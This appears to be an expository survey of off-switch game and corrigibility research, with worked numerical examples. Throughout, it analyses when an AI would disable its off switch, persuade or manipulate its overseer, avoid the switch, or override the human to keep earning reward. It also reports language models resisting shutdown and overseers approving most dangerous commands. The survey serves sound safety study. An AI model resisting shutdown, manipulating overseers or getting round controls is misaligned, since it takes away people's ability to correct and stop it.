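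Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers an ideal decision-maker's expected utility, since the decision-maker can always ignore it. Before the robot acts, the human's choice reveals whether U is positive, and she chooses as the robot would if it knew U.

A robot that is already certain of U learns nothing from her. Equation 1 then reduces to −U(1 − π(U)) if U is positive and to Uπ(U) if U is negative. Both are zero if she is rational and below zero if she might err, so a robot that is certain is at best indifferent to its switch. (In the paper's Equation 4 these two cases appear interchanged. As printed, they would make Δ non-negative for every human, which contradicts the corollary they are meant to prove.)

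### A worked example

Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and p is above one half. Acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. Waiting for a rational human is worth 10p, because she stops every bad action. The incentive to defer is the difference, 10(1 − p). A robot that is 60 percent sure the action is good gains 4 by waiting, and one that is 95 percent sure gains 0.5.

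Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e, which simplifies to 10(p − e), and the incentive becomes

Δ = 10(1 − p − e).

The robot defers only if the human's error rate, e, is below 1 − p, the probability the robot assigns to being wrong itself. This threshold is 40 percent at p = 0.6 and 5 percent at p = 0.95.

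| Her error rate | Incentive to defer, p = 0.6 | Incentive to defer, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3% | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 3 | −0.5 |
| 45% | −0.5 | −4 |

Researchers still use this simplified form. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) recasts the game using the probability that the action is better than switching off and the probability that the human chooses rationally.

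The confident robot objects to a 10 percent error rate mostly because of false alarms. Out of 1,000 proposals, it expects 950 to be good, and the human would stop 95 of those. She would also stop 45 of the 50 bad ones, but the gain from that is less than half the loss from her false alarms.

### Humans who err at random

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the human's rationality as a premise, but they call it a strong assumption that is untenable in many situations, and they relax it in the second half of their paper. They give the example of a self-driving car on its way to preschool with a toddler as its only passenger. It would be irresponsible to design the car to offer the child an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it is supposed to do, and a toddler could hardly recognise a fault in its driving, let alone respond to one sensibly.

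They model a fallible human as noisily rational, meaning that she errs at random and more rarely when more is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The number β measures how erratic she is. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows without limit her choices approach a coin toss. With β = 5, she wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 45 percent of the time, an action worth 10 about 12 percent of the time, and an action worth 50 about once in 22,000 times.

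Theorem 2 gives the incentive for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A standard identity for normal distributions splits the value of waiting into μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)], where π′ is the rate at which her chance of approving rises with U. Subtracting the value of the better alternative, which is μ or 0, leaves

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because her choices respond to U, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. The robot prefers to wait if the first term is larger.

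With made-up numbers, the formula gives these incentives for two robots that both expect the action to be worth 2:

| Robot's belief about U | Rational human | Noisily rational human, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 2, standard deviation 10 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 0.01 | −0.8 |

The car with the toddler is an extreme case of the bottom right cell.

A robot can be too uncertain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants, and varied how much uncertainty the robot retained afterwards. The robot was most valuable to the customer when its uncertainty was exactly what the evidence justified. Additional uncertainty kept strengthening its incentive to defer but made it less useful.

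The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. The human can veto a proposal, but the robot still has to find a good one. If it can book any of 200 flights and ignores what it knows about her tastes, she can veto a bad flight but still won't have a good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer that it will be harder to give AI systems an incentive to accept oversight as their decisions become more complex.

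In the off-switch game, the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable its switch, consult that source, and then decide what to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources among the conditions for deference, along with a robot whose uncertainty is well calibrated and a human who is rational enough.

### Other patterns of error

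The normal distribution and the particular error curve are conveniences. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the robot any belief about U and reduce its decision to five numbers. These are the probability p that the action is good, the average gain G if it is, the average loss L if it isn't, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each case. If f is the probability that she stops a good action and c the probability that she catches a bad one, then

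value of waiting = p(1 − f)G − (1 − p)(1 − c)L.

(The loss term in their printed theorem contains the chance of a correct choice, but their proof has the chance of a wrong one, which is right.) Waiting beats acting if

(1 − p) × c × L > p × f × G,

so the harm she can be expected to prevent must exceed the good she can be expected to block. With G and L both 10 and an error rate of e in each direction, this reduces to the rule in the worked example.

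Wängberg and colleagues say that their result holds for arbitrary patterns of human error, but the formula multiplies the human's average reliability by the average gain, which is correct only if her reliability doesn't depend on the size of the gain. Suppose good actions are worth either 1 or 19, with equal probability, and she wrongly stops half of the small ones and none of the large ones. She is right 75 percent of the time and the average gain is 10, so the formula gives waiting a value of 7.5 per good action, but the true value is 9.75. A noisily rational human also errs more often when the gain is small, so the five numbers are not enough to describe the human of Theorem 2.

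Game theory assumes rational players, so Wängberg and colleagues model a human who errs as a perfectly rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this artificial because hardly anyone aims for the worst result. But when there are only two options, the wrong choice is also the worst one, so the objection does not affect the calculations.

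Benavoli and colleagues add a step at the start of the game, in which the human tells the robot which options she prefers, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her utility function from these comparisons and then decides whether to propose something new. Random noise affects both her comparisons and her use of the switch, and matters most when she values two options almost equally. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot never disables the switch if she is rational, and that if she isn't, the robot leaves the switch enabled only if it is uncertain about her utility.

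In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred to her. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

### Real overseers

All these models assume that the human's errors are either random noise or occur at known rates that the robot can allow for. Recent experiments measure how people respond when an AI system proposes an answer or an action.

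The closest match to the game is an AI coding agent that asks the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work in a test environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these dangerous commands. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

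In the noisily rational model, a human approves a harmful action less than half the time at any value of β, but these testers approved harmful actions 86 percent of the time. Their errors went in one direction and became more frequent with repetition.

These figures come from a company that published them to support replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own code, so a tester may have lost nothing by approving commands without reading them. She may even have been choosing rationally by her own utility function, but that doesn't help anyone relying on her to catch dangerous commands.

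The inequality for waiting gives a rough idea of how a robot would respond to such an overseer. Suppose she catches 13.6 percent of bad actions and stops 3 percent of good ones, the share of ordinary requests that users reject. If a bad action does as much harm as a good one does good, the robot waits rather than acts only if it puts the chance that the action is bad at 18 percent or more. If a bad action does a hundred times as much harm, the robot waits when that chance is between about 0.2 and 1.1 percent. Above 1.1 percent it switches itself off, because she would let too many bad actions through.

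If the overseer approves everything, waiting for her decision is worth exactly as much as acting, because the action goes ahead either way. The robot therefore has no reason to disable the switch, but the switch no longer protects anyone. Δ measures only whether the robot will submit to oversight, so it does not show whether the oversight achieves anything.

The same users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of its individual commands. Some of these rejections will be matters of taste, but the difference suggests that an overseer's reliability varies, perhaps with what she has to judge and how often. The model treats that reliability, β, as a fixed property of the person.

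Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning problems, many with an optional chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer either correctly or incorrectly. In their first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one experiment with 359 participants, people who consulted the chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and its wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time. In the terms of Theorem 2, their approval rose only slightly with the quality of the proposal. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback on each answer reduced the effect but did not remove it.

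Expertise helps, but not enough to justify assuming that the human chooses rationally. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. As the review notes, the system was simulated and wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, so the figures do not directly apply to clinical practice.

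The human in the game always knows U. A real overseer is often unsure, and the cautious response is to admit it and stop the action. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer a question. When people had access to AI advice, most of it wrong, they almost never declined, and they gave more wrong answers with more confidence. When they were paid for accuracy, they consulted the AI less and declined somewhat more often.

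The value of oversight depends on how often people are right when the AI system is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from over 420 people to questions that test knowledge, fact-checking, reading of long documents and detection of deception. On the test questions, a majority vote of the people was right 49.9 percent of the time and the AI model, GPT-5-mini, 68.9 percent. The vote was right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, a little under a third of the model's errors. Replacing the model's answers with the vote would therefore have corrected about 9 percent of the answers and changed about 28 percent from right to wrong.

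Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions where the model was unsure. The participants' accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, mainly because they accepted correct suggestions. They did not improve significantly where the model was wrong. The participants were not specialists, and the model was a small one from 2025. On one of the three deception datasets, people did slightly better than the model (83.3 against 81.7 percent), so human judgement may still add something to some kinds of oversight.

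### A robot that can change her mind

In the game, the robot chooses whether to ask the human but cannot influence how she answers, because π is a fixed function. A real AI system writes the message in which it asks, so its wording could influence her answer.

Suppose the robot in the worked example is 95 percent sure, and the human errs 10 percent of the time. Acting is worth 9 and waiting 8.5, so the robot would disable the switch. If it also had a fourth option, sending a message so persuasive that she approves whatever it proposes, this would be worth 9 too, because the action would always go ahead. The robot would then be indifferent between disabling the switch and persuading her not to use it, and would prefer persuasion if disabling the switch reduced its payoff at all. The game's notation would represent this persuasion as waiting for her decision, which is the desired behaviour.

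A robot that faces a rational human has no motive to manipulate her, since honest waiting is worth 9.5. It also has no such motive if it can explain the action well enough for her to judge it correctly, which is also worth 9.5. The robot therefore has a motive to manipulate her when it expects her to err more often than it does and can't correct her errors by informing her, which is the same condition that gives it a motive to disable the switch.

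*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 participants discussed an issue by text with either an AI system or a human persuader and rated their agreement before and after. The AI systems shifted opinions on British policy issues by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI system raised donations by 21.3 percent of the bonus, and the canvassers by 6.6 percent.

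The advantage seems to come from the volume of information. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human speed and message length. Under those limits, they did no better than coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell them apart. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the other party had made things up.

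These experiments concern political opinions and donations, and the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade. They do not show that a system would manipulate its overseer unprompted, or that a technical reviewer would be as easy to persuade as a survey participant, although Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI could persuade human auditors as a risk. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This decline helps little with an off switch, because the overseer has to decide while the conversation is fresh.

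People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. Over the first four, some assistants always argued for the correct answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the reliable assistant 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant still persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the reliable one 38 percent.

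An off switch gives the human this kind of feedback on only some decisions. She may see what an action does if she lets it go ahead, but if she presses the switch, she never finds out whether it would have harmed her.

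## The off-switch game when the robot's model is wrong or the human sees less

The off-switch game assumes the robot has the right list of possible values for its action, U, and the human knows which value is true. If either assumption fails, a robot whose only goal is to satisfy her preferences may still override her, even if she never makes a mistake.

### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents a small game in which a robot has a programming error. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game. Carey's game is abstract, so the story here is invented, but the numbers are Carey's.

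A robot can clean a floor with soap or with solvent. Soap is worth 1 to the owner. Solvent is worth 2 if she doesn't care about her varnish and −50 if she does, and half of all owners care. The value of solvent is therefore 2 − 52θ, where θ is 1 for an owner who cares and 0 for one who doesn't. The owner knows θ and gives orders. The robot treats her orders as evidence about θ, but assumes a chance of just under 1 percent that she picks an order at random. Nine out of ten robots have the correct formula. In the tenth, a programmer typed a plus instead of the minus, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ, and it never considers that the formula might be wrong.

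The faulty robot values solvent at 2 or 54 and soap at 1, so it uses solvent whatever the owner says. If she cares about her varnish, she loses 50. This happens in 5 percent of games and lowers the average by 2.5. The other games add at most 1.45 to it, because half of all games are worth 2 and another 45 percent are worth 1. The best possible average is therefore −1.05.

Now suppose the owner can order the robot to shut down after it has picked up the solvent. Shutting down is worth 0. The faulty robot compares 0 with 2 or 54 and carries on, so the average stays at −1.05.

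This robot is as uncertain about θ as it should be, but its uncertainty doesn't help because it rates solvent as good under both values of θ. Theorem 1's guarantee that a robot in the off-switch game will prefer to wait requires the robot to give some probability to U being negative, and this robot gives none. The shutdown order doesn't change its beliefs about θ either. By its formula, neither kind of owner would ever want a shutdown, so it treats the order as a random slip, equally likely from either kind. Both probabilities therefore stay at one half, however many orders it receives.

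Adding the correct formula to the robot's hypotheses would fix this error. Suppose the robot gives the correct formula a prior of one tenth and puts the chance of a random shutdown order at about 1 in 300. A single shutdown order raises its probability that solvent would do harm from 5 percent to about 94 percent, so the robot obeys. But Carey points out that an error in the prior or in the discount factor can cause the same problem. A robot protected against all such errors would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and no computer could do that much Bayesian reasoning.

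The game in Carey's example has a negative value only because the error rate and the loss are large. With fewer than about 6 faulty robots in 100, it would be worth playing, but the off switch is useless against the faulty robots at any error rate. The example does not estimate how common such errors are.

Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot test its model by obeying every order for a trial period. Afterwards, it acts on its own judgement only if the model predicted those orders accurately. Carey's counterexample is a robot that cannot tell a better action from a worse one. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the worse action forever. If the better action is shutting down, the robot never obeys the switch again.

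### Hard-coded obedience

The designers could instead program the robot to shut down whenever the owner orders it to, and to calculate only its other decisions. She can then order soap and shut the robot down if it picks up the solvent anyway. A working robot yields 1 and a faulty one 0, so this routine is worth 0.9 on average. An owner who uses it only if she cares about her varnish does better, with 1.45, which is the earlier −1.05 plus the 2.5 previously lost to the error.

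Hard-coding works only while the robot can receive the order. In Carey's next game, the robot can take a route that avoids the state in which the switch works. The faulty robot thinks a shutdown would always be a mistake and knows that the owner occasionally gives random orders, so it takes that route. The loss is again 2.5, and no policy the owner could adopt makes the game worth playing.

Carey considers two ways of rewarding the robot so that it stays within reach. One is a large reward for shutting down, but this makes the working robots shut down too, and the game is then worth 0. The other is to give a robot that shuts down exactly the reward it expected from continuing. If avoiding the switch would leave it even slightly worse off, it stays within reach and the owner can again secure 0.9. If avoiding the switch would leave it slightly better off, perhaps because it can use the switch's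 parts for something else, it avoids the switch and the game is a losing one again. Designers could try to keep the robot exactly indifferent, but then nothing determines what it does. Requiring it to obey whenever it is indifferent would make it defer in every state where the switch works, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

Carey concluded that a shutdown mechanism should work even if parts of the robot's prior or reward function are wrong. It should be a small, separate piece of code that engineers can verify. Only that code would then have to be perfect, but the rest of the robot must still have no incentive to remove or avoid it. Carey thought such a system was feasible but did not build one.

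### A human who sees less than the robot

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the robot's model correct and the human perfectly rational, and changes only what each can see.

In their main example, a woman asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant gets hold of some code, which is equally likely to be legacy code that works only on 1.0 or modern code that works only on 2.0. Only the assistant knows which it has. It can run the code at once, wait for her permission, or give up, which is worth 0. Running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

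| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she learns nothing about the code from a request for permission. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The expected payoff is 1.

Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only when the code is modern. She follows the same rule as before, but she can now infer from a request that the code is modern, so both of her answers are correct. The four equally likely cases yield 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well, so the best assistant for a perfectly rational human acts without asking her half the time.

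Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant's observations add no information about the situation to the human's, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always waits, even if the human's information is incomplete. The original off-switch game meets this condition because the human knows U. If instead the human's observations add nothing to the assistant's, the assistant never needs to wait.

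The assistant can also make deference optimal by reporting everything it has seen. If it can tell her "legacy" or "modern" before she decides, she allows only the two matching cases, and always waiting is worth 2, the maximum in this game. But when communication is only partial, Garber and colleagues construct games in which one additional message changes the assistant's best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

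Giving the human more information can also reduce deference. In a second version of the example, the operating system is equally likely to be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always waits. She agrees on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1. If she sees the whole number, the best assistant runs type A code without asking and waits only with type B. She can then infer from a request that the code is type B, so she needs to refuse only on 1.0. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant always waited. With only the first digit, she couldn't have used that information, because she couldn't tell 1.0 from 1.1.

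In this example less deference leaves her better off, and Garber and colleagues prove that more information never lowers the best payoff the pair can achieve. They are still concerned because the payoff in a model may leave out part of what a person wants. Carey's sign error is another reason for concern, because if an assistant with a faulty formula asks less often, she has fewer chances to stop it.

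These optimal policies require her to understand what a request implies. If she instead judges only by what she sees herself, giving her better information can still make the best assistant wait less, and in some games it also lowers the payoff. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such situations arise outside constructed examples.

### When asking has a price

Garber and colleagues also assume that asking does not itself reduce the payoff. They credit *CIRL Corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) with showing that the original game's main results need this assumption.

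In the earlier worked example, an action was worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and a robot gained 10(1 − p) by waiting for a rational human. If answering costs her c in time and attention, the gain is

10(1 − p) − c.

With c = 1, the robot waits only if it is less than 90 percent sure that the action is good. A robot that is 95 percent sure would gain 0.5 from her answer, which isn't worth the interruption.

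If the robot's confidence is justified, it is right not to ask the human. But the formula uses the robot's own estimate of p, which is 1 for Carey's faulty robot. A robot that is certain its action is good is indifferent between acting and waiting for a rational human when asking doesn't lower its payoff, so it will act if asking lowers that payoff even slightly.

### Rewarding deference directly

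Later work replaces these assumptions with others. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, no longer tries to derive deference from uncertainty. (A corrigible agent is one that accepts correction and shutdown.) Nayebi's agent maximises a weighted sum of five separate utilities, and the first of them rewards waiting for its own sake. The weights in this table are made up, as is the range of the task utility:

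| Utility | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 4 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the switch works as before, down to −1 | 3 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 2 |
| Low impact | 0 if the action forecloses no options, down to −1 | 1 |
| Task | between −10 and +10 | 0.01 |

Theorem 1 covers a single round of Garber and colleagues' game, with messages from the agent added. If the weights are far enough apart, under every optimal policy the agent waits, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth, and pursues the task only as far as this allows. In the example, an agent that acts without permission loses 8 points on deference and can gain at most 4 on truthfulness, 1 on impact and 0.2 on the task.

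This holds regardless of who knows what and how badly the human chooses. The theorem assumes that the agent has these five utilities with these weights, instead of assuming a rational human and a well-informed prior. A sign error in the first utility would produce an agent that gains 8 points by not waiting. Nayebi allows for small errors in learned utilities and proves that the probability of a violation in one round grows at most in proportion to the error. But the bound uses the largest error over all possible histories, whereas ordinary training measures average error on the training examples.

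An agent that always waits may not be useful to anyone, and Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. Guaranteeing that the human does not lose on average requires two more assumptions: switching off must do no harm on average, and she must always press the switch when, given what she knows, acting is worse than stopping. The second assumption brings back much of the requirement that the overseer be rational. Anthropic's paid testers would not satisfy it, since they let 86 percent of clearly dangerous commands through.

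Ranked utilities also face the objection that an agent maximising expected value may ignore every utility except the top one. When outcomes are uncertain, two options rarely tie exactly on the top utility, so the agent sacrifices all the lower-ranked utilities for the slightest gain in it. Nayebi's agent avoids this problem in a single round because every option that involves waiting scores exactly +1 on deference. Over many rounds, the points add up and the agent may be able to influence how many more it will collect, so these options may no longer tie.

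Suppose the human is about to switch the agent off permanently, after which it scores nothing, and γ is 0.9. If the agent waits, it earns 4 points for deference now. If it instead takes one unapproved action that keeps her from ever pressing the switch, it loses 4 points now and earns up to 36 later. Penalties for tampering, lying and high impact would take away about 8 points, so the agent would still score higher by overriding her once so that it could keep asking for her permission.

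Nayebi's theorem for many rounds excludes this case, but it covers only extremely short-sighted agents. For each safety rank, the margin by which a violation loses must exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible score. The margin for low impact is always smaller than the fourth weight, and S is more than four times the fourth weight. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. A reward three steps away then counts for less than 1/700 of an immediate one. Nayebi suggests enlarging the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but S grows with them. The guarantee of benefit over many rounds is even narrower, because it requires the average task utility, even in the worst safe situation, to be at least as high as the maximum that any round allows.

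The proofs also assume that nobody changes the five utilities. If an attacker can rewrite the agent, no program can decide in every case whether the rewritten agent will ever misbehave, because such a program would solve the halting problem. Nayebi shows that an efficient randomised check can test for misbehaviour within a limited number of steps.

### Giving both players the same interests

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds a control layer to an already trained AI agent. At every step, the agent proposes an action and chooses whether to "play" (carry it out) or "ask". At the same moment, the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". She can correct the agent only if it asks and she oversees.

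The main theorem says that if the agent gains by switching from "ask" to "play" in some state, the human does not lose. It assumes that the game is a Markov potential game, meaning that whenever one player changes policy, that player's expected reward changes by exactly as much as a single function Φ, which is the same for both players. It also assumes that the human never benefits from being asked, except through Φ. The theorem makes no assumption about her rationality or about what the agent knows.

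The proof takes two lines. If the agent gains by playing, Φ rises by the same amount. The human's expected reward changes by the rise in Φ plus a remainder, which is non-negative by the second assumption.

So the theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same reward, and the theorem is then trivial, because anything that raises one player's reward also raises the other's. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this case is straightforward, and treat the assumptions as a specification for designers to meet. They also prove that if the two players' rewards each differ from a common one by at most κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), which is 40 when κ is 0.1 and γ is 0.99.

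Their shared reward penalises unsafe actions, requests and oversight. A second theorem shows that if any safe pair of policies exists, one such pair needs the least oversight, and neither player can then reduce the penalty by changing only its own policy without giving up safety. Here the designer has to list the unsafe actions in every state. If the designer omits a hazard, the shared reward gives neither player a reason to guard against it.

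In one experiment, Overman and Bayati put lava in the path of a simulated agent that had learned its route without lava. The overseer could recognise lava but corrected the agent only by choosing a safe move at random. Safety violations fell from about 15 percent to zero during training. In another experiment, one language model played the agent and another played the human in 144 tasks that involve software tools, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked for oversight in 99.4 percent of risky situations and 3.9 percent of safe ones. Training on the shared reward evidently works when both players respond to it. Real overseers have not been trained on that reward, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with people to future work.

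### Requests that carry information

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, combines the same choices with private information on both sides. The human knows what she values, and the agent knows how good its proposal is. (In a contextual bandit, the actions in one round do not change the situation in the next.)

A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. Given how she values the outcomes, the grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30 percent, so she expects the grab to be worth

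0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

If the human treats a request as routine, she approves the grab. Asking lowers their shared payoff by 100, so the robot has no reason to ask for an approval it would get anyway. It grabs without asking and brings down the stack. Both players have done the best they could for their shared payoff, given how she interprets requests.

Suppose both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. When it asks, she can infer that the grab is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot doesn't know whether she cares more about safety or speed, but asking is worthwhile as long as it puts at least a 12 percent probability (100/840) on her wanting to stop a hazardous grab. Her prior estimate of the hazard no longer affects whether the robot should ask. Without this shared understanding, she would intervene only if she already put the risk above 34 percent.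 Tong calls the cases between the two rules a "slab" of avoidable harm.

For this operator, the understanding raises the average payoff from 49 to 271 (0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 100). The original game assumes that she knows what the action is worth, whereas Tong's better result assumes that she knows what a request means and acts on it in the same round.

Nayebi's agent always asks and waits, so its requests tell the operator nothing about the shelf. Its truthfulness score does not make it warn her either, because saying nothing is not lying. She would approve the grab at an expected value of 49. Her approval satisfies Nayebi's assumption about the human, but the grab still brings down the stack whenever the bracket gives way.

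Experience can correct an operator who ignores requests. In the example, a hazardous grab causes an accident nine times in ten, and that accident could not happen on a sound shelf, so she soon learns the truth from it. The robot can also ask even though she will ignore the request this time, so that she takes the next one seriously. Tong proves that always asking about hazards beats never asking if the robot thinks it likely enough that she is someone who would stop them. The threshold probability is the earlier 12 percent divided by γ, or about 13 percent if γ is 0.9. The result covers two types of human and two types of proposal, with independent beliefs about them. The best policy over many rounds remains unknown.

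### Which conditions real systems meet

Researchers disagree about which of these situations resembles a real AI system. Anyone who expects a system to defer for the reasons in the off-switch theorem has to show that it meets the conditions in *The Veto Variable*. Carey's robot lacks the well-calibrated uncertainty that those conditions require, and an assistant that can read its user's old emails may have another source of information about what she wants.

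Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks whether it is difficult to build a competent agent that shuts down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. People usually argue that it is, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would set back many of them. Even if staying on serves one goal, it may not serve all of them taken together. This puts a burden of proof on people who predict resistance, who need to say what the agent's goals are and how it weighs them.

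Carey's game makes this reply less reassuring. The faulty robot's only goal is the owner's welfare, and it ruins her floor because it calculates her welfare wrongly. But Carey shows only that such failures are possible. Thorstad is asking for evidence that they are likely in systems capable of causing a catastrophe, and a constructed game can't provide that evidence.

Thorstad also examines the philosopher Elliott Thornley's theorem that an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed. One premise is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not the interference itself. Nayebi's agent violates this premise by design, because its first two utilities penalise acting without permission and tampering with the switch. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, although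 it may still override the human for the sake of future points.

Experimenters have observed current language models resisting shutdown. The off-switch theorem does not apply to these models, because nobody built them to maximise a particular human's utility while tracking their own uncertainty about it.

The disagreement matters in practice because precautions reduce performance. Thorstad argues that the technical solutions researchers have developed for the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", and that whether this tax is worthwhile depends on how common resistance is and where it comes from. An agent that must ask before every action performs worse even on harmless tasks, and it takes up its overseer's attention.

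## An agent in a sealed room: fixed outputs and a closed door

An agent that resists oversight usually does so because it could gain something in the outside world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that could gain nothing there, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI is a relative of AIXI and needs far more computation than any real computer could provide, but the paper accompanies its safety theorem with a design for the sealed room that would house it.

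### One episode at a time

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Its only actions are strings of text of limited length, which appear on a screen. The operator reads each one and enters his own string and a reward between 0 and 1. After a fixed number of steps the episode ends and he may leave. If he presses the button to open the door early, the computer first records a reward of 0 for every remaining step, then unlocks the door. The next episode begins only when an operator comes in and starts it.

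Cohen and colleagues argue in four steps that this agent has no use for power outside the room:

- BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the reward of the present episode.
- It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
- By then the operator has already given all of that episode's rewards.
- So nothing BoMAI could bring about outside would raise the reward it is maximising.

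Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an episode has 20 steps and honest work earns 0.6 per step, or 12 in total. After five steps, BoMAI could persuade the operator to go out and build a machine that enters the maximum reward forever. It would then finish the episode with only the 3 it had already earned. The machine would raise the reward of every later episode, but BoMAI gives those no weight. AIXI, which adds up rewards far into the future, would send the operator to build it.

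### Learning from a mentor

BoMAI does not know at the outset how the door works. Like AIXI, it considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then plans each episode with the single most probable program. Because trying things at random could be disastrous, a second person, the mentor, sometimes chooses the actions for a whole episode. The probability of this is

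p = min{1, η × expected information gain},

where η is a constant and the information gain is how much BoMAI expects to learn about the world and about the mentor.

BoMAI calls on the mentor less and less. If it calls on her with probability p, the expected information gain from doing so must be at least p/η, so it gains at least p²/η on average from that episode. BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so the sum of p² over all episodes is also finite. But the bound on that sum is large if BoMAI's prior gives the truth little weight. If the true environment and the mentor's true policy each have a prior weight of one in a thousand, the bound contains a factor of a million.

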